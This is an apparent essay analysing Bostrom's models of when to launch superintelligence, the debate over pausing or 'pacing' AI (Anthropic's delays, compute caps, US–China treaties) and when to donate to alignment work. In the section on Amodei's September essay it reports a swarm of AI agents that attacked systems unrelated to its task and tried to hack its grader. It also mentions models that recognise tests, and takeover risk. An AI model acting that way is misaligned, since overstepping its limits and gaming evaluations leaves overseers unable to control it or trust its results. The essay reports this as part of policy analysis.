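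Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a good launch from 80 to 82 per cent, a gain of one-fortieth. It also loses one-fortieth of the people who might have benefited, so the gain and the loss cancel out. More exactly, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. With *m*₀ at 0.025, *m*₁ at 0.0007 and *r* at 0.105 (a cut of a tenth each year), the threshold is 18.6 per cent. If the risk is already lower, people should launch at once. If it is higher, they should wait until it has come down that far, however high it was to begin with.

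The first row of the table is Bostrom's result for this rate of safety progress. The other rows show the same case in his later models, each of which keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | 1% risk now | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | at once | at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | at once | at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years | 17.8 years |
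| Life after launch is twice as good | at once | at once | at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years | 13.2 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | at once | at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years | 14.4 years |

Both fast and slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and only years of life count, the best wait is 9.4 years when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. The best wait is only 1.7 years when it removes nine-tenths, because most of the risk is soon gone. When it removes a hundredth, launching at once is best, because most people would be dead before waiting reduced the risk much.

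Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. People then have less reason to risk their present lives for the chance to live for centuries, so it becomes best to wait longer. Discounting has a much larger effect on the simplest model, where the break-even risk falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Much of the 97 per cent therefore comes from giving years of life more than a thousand years away the same weight as next year.

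If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people should launch earlier, but this effect levels off. The best date is nearly the same whether life becomes ten times better or a thousand times better. At either level, the best date depends almost entirely on people's chances of living until the launch and surviving it, and a better life afterward doesn't change those chances.

Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less as they get more of them. To allow for this, Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics in which the value of a life grows as its length to the power 0.74. The correction is mild. Someone with forty years left who valued life this way, without discounting future years, would still accept a coin flip between dying immediately and living 102 more years, which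 many people would surely refuse too.

### The old, the sick and the young

These models treat humanity as a single average patient, but people would want different launch dates. An ill person with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should accept a launch at any risk below about 48 per cent, if only length of life matters and safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes for everyone after the launch, so a year's delay makes the launch safer without reducing that person's life expectancy.

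Bostrom thinks prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, should favour speed in this conflict. The old, sick and poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many can't wait for better odds. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The result would be different if extra years added little value to a life after about seventy. Dying young would still be a misfortune, but living to 1,400 would be little better than living to 70, so the young would have a strong claim to a long delay. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks old age seems worth little now mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one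 month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value another year, but not much evidence of how anyone would value another thousand.

The single average patient also makes waiting look more expensive than it is. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or fewer than one in a hundred of the eight billion alive. The model has one in forty dying. An average of forty years may be right, but most of the deaths come late in those forty years, whereas the model spreads them as if a child were as likely to die this year as a 90-year-old. With the actual death rate in the formula, the threshold falls from 18.6 per cent to about 6, and the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years. (It would be slightly shorter in practice, since the existing population would age in the meantime.)

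### Why the pause comes at the end

The remaining models replace steady safety progress with Bostrom's "safety windfall", a burst of progress after AGI arrives, which his figures make very large. In one scenario AGI is ten years away, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. During a pause before deployment, it removes 30 per cent of what remains in the first 3.6 months and a further 25 per cent in the following year. The rate then returns to 5 per cent a year for five years before falling to 2 per cent. The first 3.6 months of the pause remove more risk than the five years before it.

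If the risk today is 50 per cent, it falls to 30 per cent by the time AGI is ready. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to make the quick gains in safety, and the launch then carries a risk of about 16 per cent. If the risk today is 99 per cent, the best pause is still 1.3 years, but the launch has a 31 per cent chance of killing everyone. A short pause is best here because a longer one would add little safety, even though the danger may still be very high.

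The same assumption also favours reaching AGI sooner. If safety work achieves little until AGI exists, waiting for AGI mostly means that more people die first. When Bostrom lets the planner bring AGI forward as well, the best plan in the 50 per cent case is to have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Compared with keeping the original date for AGI, this plan launches ten years earlier and raises the risk at launch from about 16 per cent to 26. It is clearly better at the model's death rate of one in forty, but at the actual death rate the two plans are about equal.

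Nobody has had a finished AGI to study, so the size of the burst is a guess. It may be too optimistic if the AGI can recognise tests. Anyone who shares Soares's view that the key work is serial also has no reason to expect a 30 per cent cut in under four months. Without the burst, rushing to AGI sacrifices years of safety work for little more than an earlier launch.

Another model replaces the fixed pause with a series of safety tests. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 per cent of the time, so a few tests usually expose a very dangerous system, but it is hard to tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent and lengthens the average pause from 1.5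 years to 3. As Bostrom points out, tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but he left it out because the paper was getting too long, and he says he may never get to it. He also leaves out matters he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply set the date of AGI.

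A badly designed pause could also do more harm than no pause. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. An exemption for national security could move AI development into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI training stops, progress may speed up suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary halt could also become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

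### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds the attitude of Bostrom's paper abhorrent, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI. He notes that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent, which happens in the second model when safety work achieves nothing. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which Bostrom can promote the bold claim that the world should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

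Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the online discussion of the paper. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study complicated ethics one part at a time. He granted that people might well quote the paper carelessly. His defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, and he treated the impersonal view in much the same way in 2003. But his conclusion offers readers a practical slogan, and the first half of it, about hurrying to AGI, has little support without the person-affecting assumption.

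Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of launching can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One commenter objected that the simplest model would then justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. That bargain is better than Bostrom's for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, since the survivors could have children, whereas his has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody. Bostrom answered that calling a 97 per cent risk acceptable would be highly misleading, because the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that point and ignores fairness and diminishing returns. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same.

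That last distinction can also be used against Bostrom. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether a pause would harm the people who died waiting for a cure. One said that it would, just as holding a gun to a surgeon's head would harm the patient. Another replied that a late cure is a missed benefit, and that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose fumes caused the disease but not the scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. Bostrom counts a death from the launch the same as a death from waiting. Anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one should want a lower risk before launching than his calculation allows.

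The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient chooses an operation and risks only their own life, but the people who launch a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Häggström thinks that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he proposes consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people offered a thousand years of life at a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would think the person making the offer was on drugs. Bostrom told Kulveit that working out the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it, and that the actual decision will probably come from processes that are far from ideal. His reply answers the charge that the paper would take the decision away from the public, but it leaves open what anyone should do if the public reads the analysis and still refuses.

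People also have wishes that a count of healthy years leaves out. Kulveit mentioned wanting their children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had addressed the first in his paper, arguing that love for children and grandchildren, a reason to wait, roughly cancels love for parents and grandparents, a reason to hurry. That argument works only for relatives who are already alive. Another participant said that voters plainly care about later generations, since governments plan the storage of nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on comforts for current citizens and leave the debts to later generations.

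Both can be right, because even a small concern for future generations greatly changes how long it is best to wait. One commenter reprogrammed Bostrom's second model to see what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the best wait grows from eight months to eleven years. The risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6.

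Finally, the benefits may be smaller than Bostrom assumes, or may go to fewer people. If superintelligence adds only twenty years to the average life, and each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, the break-even risk in the simplest model falls from 97 per cent to about 15. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get the 1,400 years, average life expectancy rises by less than five hours, and the break-even risk is about one in 78,000. Another participant feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, which the models leave out. The models may also err in the other direction, because Bostrom doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily kill everyone.

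### Four inputs

The same formula shows how much the answer depends on whose lives count and what else might kill them. For the impersonal view, the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe replaces the ordinary death rate, since only an existential catastrophe would deprive humanity of its future. The table assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the other existential risks.

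| Who counts, and the yearly danger of waiting | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, 2.5% die each year (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 8 months |
| Existing people, 0.8% die each year (about the actual rate) | 6% | 11 years |
| All future generations, 1% chance of another catastrophe each year | 9% | 8 years |
| All future generations, 0.1% chance of another catastrophe each year | 0.9% | 29 years |

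Someone who cares about all future generations but thinks the world is extremely dangerous should therefore launch sooner than someone who cares only about existing people and uses the actual death rate. The best pause would also be shorter if AI systems just short of AGI made waiting more dangerous by spreading new biological weapons, and longer if medicine improved. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, due within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent. Waiting fifty years for AGI would then harm existing people about as much as waiting fewer than ten does now. Some commenters complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, even though it would change his results so much. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early.

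How long to wait depends on the initial risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, halving the risk takes about six and a half years, so someone who thinks the initial risk is 40 per cent should wait that much longer than someone who thinks it is 20 per cent. People with the same values can therefore disagree by many years about the right date just because one of them thinks AI is riskier.

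The two moral views differ most in how they respond to the speed of safety progress. Evidence that alignment research is going slowly is a reason to hurry on one view and to wait much longer on the other. Suppose that safety work removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, perhaps because the delay has also deprived researchers of new models to study. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who counts only existing people should then launch at once, even at a risk of 50 per cent, because those people will die before the work makes much difference. Someone who counts all future generations, and puts the yearly chance of another catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, should wait 79 years for a risk of 20 per cent to fall to 9 per cent.

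## Whether AI can be slowed, and by how much

In Bostrom's models, a planner picks when to launch superintelligence. Real developers control only their own work. If one of them stops for a year, that may delay dangerous AI by a few months, or by only a few days.

### Why a pause delays AI by less than its own length

When one company pauses, its competitors carry on. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the second and stops for a year. The second company catches up after three months and leads from then on, so the pause delays dangerous AI by three months at most, however long it lasts.

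Research inside the company also usually continues during a delay. A developer that postpones a large training run can keep testing ideas in small ones, then start the large run with whatever better methods its staff have found. The delayed model is better than the one originally planned, which makes up for part of the lost time.

Computing power also accumulates. Suppose a company's stock of chips grows fourfold every year, and each year it plans to train a model with four times the computing power of the last. If it trains nothing for a year but keeps buying chips, it can still train the following year's model on schedule. The pause removes one model and delays later ones only to the extent that the missing model would have helped research. It also replaces two fourfold increases with one sixteenfold increase, so safety researchers never get to study the model in between. A one-year pause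 delays AI by a full year only if competitors, small experiments and chip purchases all stop too.

### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's six weeks

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, a few months later.

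Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but the institute also wanted independent experts to audit shared safety rules and governments to track large pools of computing power. Work on both could have started without more advanced models, and the proposals of 2026 include both again.

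By September 2026 Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.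 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei described the steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were to protect the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a stolen copy) and to improve its alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company had also moved dozens of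 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

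### What six weeks and fourteen days achieve

The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its model gave a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research goes on during the six weeks. In the group's model, computing power and algorithms can then keep improving while the big run waits. The main loss is then the help that the new model would have given to researchers. If that model would have made their work 6 per cent faster, doing without it for 42 days would cost about two and a half days. (The 6 per cent is an illustration, chosen to show how a figure of this size can arise.)

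The delay would be longer if research can't go on so smoothly without the new model. If each generation of models depends on data and tools from the one before, starting one generation six weeks late could make all its successors nearly six weeks late. So the effect on Anthropic's own schedule is probably between a few days and six weeks. The effect on the world is smaller still if a competitor is less than six weeks behind.

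The two or three days also cover only half of what Amodei was trying to do. They measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but not how much sooner alignment might be solved. If a hundred more people working on safety brought a sound alignment method forward by a month, that would gain about ten times as much time as the delay. Nobody has estimated how much time the extra people would actually save, and Soares would expect them to speed up mostly the parts of the work that don't determine when it finishes.

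The 14-day wait works differently because it applies to every new model. Amodei thinks the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and describes it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". While a company waits, it has to do its research with an older model, which has little effect when progress is slow but a larger one when progress is fast. If AI's contribution to research doubles every six months, a model that is 14 days out of date is about 5 per cent less useful than the newest one. If it doubles every month, the older model is 27 per cent less useful.

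The table shows the median delays in the AI Futures Project's models. The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the group's most recent takeoff model.

| Waiting period after each new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
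| 60 to 90 days (60 for superintelligence) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A company that could treat minor updates as the same model would lose less time. He stresses that the results are uncertain.

Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would not provide that much time. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months after every model. Each day of a 14-day wait produced a longer delay, about 2.6 days, so the delay per day may keep falling as waits get longer. A one-year delay would then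 require an even longer wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a better comparison than slowing to 50.

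Others wondered whether the six-week delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell that Anthropic had not just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows what the schedule would otherwise have been. Outsiders cannot see a training run that has not happened, so a delay is credible mainly if someone can check what the chips are doing instead.

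### A cap on computing power for research

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offered tentative proposals for American regulation in response. It defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a given jurisdiction. One proposal is to limit the capabilities of the models that companies use for AI research, as Amodei's waiting period also does.

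By November the group had a more concrete proposal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts that share from 64 per cent to 19. The share for serving customers rises from 19 per cent to 51, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4 per cent to 11. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to put something more durable in place.

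A company would show that it had complied by logging every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, user, model and data. An independent auditor would verify the totals. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every other scheme for slowing AI needs the same records. Without them, for example, a company could obey a waiting period on its declared chips and break it on undeclared ones.

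Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that basic auditing would fail against companies determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, a firm that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Work on making a model follow instructions could count as alignment or as product development, and a company under a cap would have a reason to call it alignment.

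Computing power also keeps accumulating under a cap. A company that serves more customers earns more money and can buy more chips. If the cap ended after a year with nothing to replace it, the company could immediately use its larger stock of chips for research.

### Plan A

A cap in one country can slow AI only until another country catches up. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposed a treaty in July 2026 through a detailed scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project stresses that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

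Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a plan centered on a joint system of AI regulation with China. In the scenario, the American government becomes convinced in the late 2020s that AI is getting out of control, but its analysts insist that China would continue if America slowed down alone. So each country regulates its own companies and lets the other verify what they are doing. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when it can outperform top experts, and then the countries pause. Even before the pause, the economy might double in size every year, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

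In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that inspectors could check compliance because about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries can declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars, and each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent more. According to the plan, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects.

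A strict treaty makes that last claim harder to defend. If the rules allowed only 5 per cent of declared computing power to go to capabilities research, a secret project that gathered all the undeclared 1 per cent would have about a fifth as much as all the world's legal projects combined. It could also read the legal projects' results, because the plan calls for companies to publish their research. In practice, no cheat could collect every undeclared chip, and the secret project would still have far less computing power than the legal ones. But stricter limits on legal research would make a given number of smuggled chips a larger fraction of what the legal projects have.

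The authors put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. The plan would most likely fail because the two governments never agreed, or agreed and later fell out. Monitoring equipment might show that a data centre had used more power than it declared, but officials would still have to decide whether this was a mistake or a breach of the treaty, perhaps during a quarrel about something else.

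### MIRI's agreement

MIRI would go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt advances in dangerous capabilities while letting people keep today's safe applications. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development could go ahead without risks such as extinction or geopolitical instability.

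The agreement would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and governments would verify this by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. It would also restrict dangerous research, because a limit on training weakens as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after five years a developer could reach that ability with less than half a per cent of the original amount, perhaps on a cluster small enough to hide. So the agreement would have to stop people from finding better algorithms, which is much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building because a researcher can have the key idea at home.

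If such an agreement broke down after ten years, the race would start again, possibly with far better chips. The parties could reduce that risk by destroying many of their existing chips and limiting the manufacture of new ones, but people would lose computing power they use for ordinary purposes. Under Plan A, AI development continues under supervision, which gives safety researchers stronger models to study but also brings those models closer to being dangerous. MIRI's draft is preferable if the hard part of alignment is theory, as Soares believes, and Plan A is preferable if most progress will come from experiments on advanced models.

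### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a pause can accept everything its supporters say about the danger. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it matters who builds it, and the people most willing to stop are probably the most careful. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an example in which AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60 per cent if someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent if it stays in the race and 60 per cent if it leaves.

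The example assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make the race more dangerous. If competing with Anthropic makes every company hurry, and this lowers both figures by 15 points, humanity's chance is 55 per cent with Anthropic in the race and 60 without it. Amodei accepts that leading the field also accelerates it, but thinks Anthropic's example outweighs this because other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers those practices still woefully inadequate and does not think that spreading them justifies a race to superintelligence. A slowdown that binds everyone avoids this choice, so Amodei can support one while refusing to stop alone.

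The same worry applies between countries. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American pause of a year or more might seem to give up the lead entirely. Lifland and colleagues reply that a pause would slow China too, because without new American models Chinese companies would have less to copy. Those companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation, and might steal algorithms or weights.

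Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this will matter more as AIs do more of the research. Suppose American companies have nine units and Chinese companies have one. Under a 15 per cent cap, the Americans could use 1.35 units for capabilities research. Chinese companies that used 64 per cent of theirs, the share in Larsen and Dean's example, would use 0.64. But if three American companies split their 1.35 units evenly, each would have only 0.45, and a Chinese project that pooled everything would have more than any of them. Parrack discusses this objection, along with the possibility that controls on chip exports fail. The advantage looks large enough for a one-year cap, but not for a ten-year delay, during which China could build many chips of its own.

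Lifland concludes that America should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as America could without losing. The plan's obvious weakness is that China might do better by negotiating slowly while America pauses. The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei praises, though it falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres.

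A slowdown might also drive AI development into secrecy, and not only through the military exemption that Bostrom feared. If the law restricts what companies may release, they can keep their best models for their own use. Anthropic's measures show how this could happen. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, but after 14 days it may still use such a model for its own research. The pause protects the public from hackers who would misuse the model, but it also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the company has. The best remedy is to put evaluators inside the company, which Anthropic has begun to do. Either country seems much less likely to give foreign inspectors an employee's access to a military laboratory.

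Bostrom worries that an early pause could leave people unwilling to pause later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, though he is more sympathetic to pacing, which can be tightened or relaxed. Bostrom's objection was strong in 2023, but it is weaker now that forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because there may be no later opportunity to save political support for.

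Political support for slowing AI may also grow as AI is used more. In an Associated Press–NORC poll from early October, cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Those who said "too fast" may feel differently about a slowdown that costs them money. But Leicht expects governments to try pacing AI soon, even if no good method is ready, and fears that they will choose a bad one.

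Karpf objects to the people in charge more than to the slowdown. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to go slower. A limit that binds all companies equally tends to preserve their ranking. These concerns are a reason to have governments set the limits and outsiders check them, which Amodei also wants, but they do not show that the limits are a bad idea.

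### Using the time

Amodei's question about 2023 applies to every proposal since. His answer now is that current models are an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. But an extra two years would halve the risk only if safety work removed about 29 per cent of what remains each year, nearly three times the rate in Bostrom's main example. Lifland and his colleagues don't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them, so they want many years of delay, which they think America could not get without China.

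A delay does more for alignment if people and chips also move to alignment research. In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap frees about 45 per cent of the company's computing power. Most of that goes to customers and only about 7 percentage points go to research on safety and other matters, but the company would be doing nearly three times as much of that research as before. Whether that is enough depends on whether safety research was limited by computing power or by ideas.

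Security has to come early, because a company that delays its next model while its current one is easy to steal may lose its lead to a thief. Anthropic's decision to spend part of the six weeks protecting its weights is therefore more useful than the modelled two or three days suggest. A short delay can also give governments time to arrange a longer one. The year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain would achieve little if governments spent it arguing about the cap rather than installing monitoring equipment and negotiating with China.

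Finally, somebody has to decide when the delay should end. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place, but this doesn't specify how anyone would tell when they were. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One of these limits would use perplexity, a measure equivalent to pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be better than nothing but easy to cheat. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would score poorly on the test because it predicted ordinary words badly.

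Anthropic faces a small version of the same problem in January. It can test its security by hiring people to try to steal the weights, but it has no test for alignment that everyone trusts. Its decision to start training will therefore rest largely on its own judgement that it has done enough.

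## When to give: funding under uncertain timelines

A delay to AI helps only if people use the extra time, and many alignment researchers depend on donations. A donor can give now, or invest the money and give later. Early money can found organisations and train people who go on to train others. A donor who waits usually has more to give and can see more clearly which dangers are real and which organisations do good work. But a donor who waits too long may find that the money can no longer change how AI turns out.

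### The price of waiting

Suppose the window has a 20 per cent chance of closing each year. The chance that it is still open after five years is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so money held for five years has a 67 per cent chance of going unused. An investment would have to return 25 per cent a year to make up for that. At a more ordinary 5 per cent, $1,000 grows to about $1,280, but the risk of never using it reduces its expected value to about $420.

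A 20 per cent yearly chance of transformative AI corresponds to a median of about three years. Ord's median is twelve years, which implies a yearly chance of a little under 6 per cent if it is the same every year. Money held for five years then has only a 25 per cent chance of going unused, and a yearly return of 6 per cent is enough to break even. A donor with Ord's timeline can therefore reasonably wait for better information, while one who expects AI in three years can justify waiting only with extraordinary investment returns or a strong reason to distrust every current funding option.

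### Spreading gifts over an unknown number of years

Donors can also spread their gifts over several years. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, worked out how to do this with his own savings, including money in a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for gifts to charity. Early gifts have more time to produce knock-on effects, while later gifts are better informed. He was unsure which mattered more, so he wanted to give the same amount every year until the singularity, after which he assumed his money would no longer matter.

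If the singularity were five years away, he would give 20 per cent of the fund each year, and if it were ten years away, 10 per cent. If both dates are equally likely, he puts half the fund into each plan, so he gives 15 per cent a year for five years and, if the singularity has not come by then, 5 per cent a year for the next five. If it comes in five years, a quarter of the fund goes unspent.

The full model does the same with a continuous range of dates. Each possible date *t* gets a share of the fund equal to its probability, and the donor spreads that share evenly over the years until *t*. The gift in year *T* is therefore the sum of *p*(*t*)/*t* over every date from *T* onwards. Dickens tried two distributions with a median of seven years, one of which gave more weight to very late dates. Both produced a first gift of around 20 per cent of the fund, followed by smaller ones. The first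 gift is more than a seventh of the fund because the shares for early dates are spread over only a few years. Stretching the timeline to a median of twelve years would lower the first gift to about 12 per cent, and shrinking it to four would raise it to about 35 per cent.

Dickens left out investment returns, which a commenter thought was a serious omission because funds that bet on AI might return 50 to 100 per cent a year. AI and its suppliers might be 3 per cent of the world's capital now and most of it after an intelligence explosion, which would multiply their value about thirtyfold. Someone replied that the success of these funds is public knowledge, so today's prices should already reflect it, and that shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. This disagreement matters a great deal for when to give. Thirtyfold growth in a decade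 is about 40 per cent a year, enough to justify waiting even if the window has a 20 per cent chance of closing every year. Returns of 5 per cent a year would hardly change Dickens's results.

### A funder with billions

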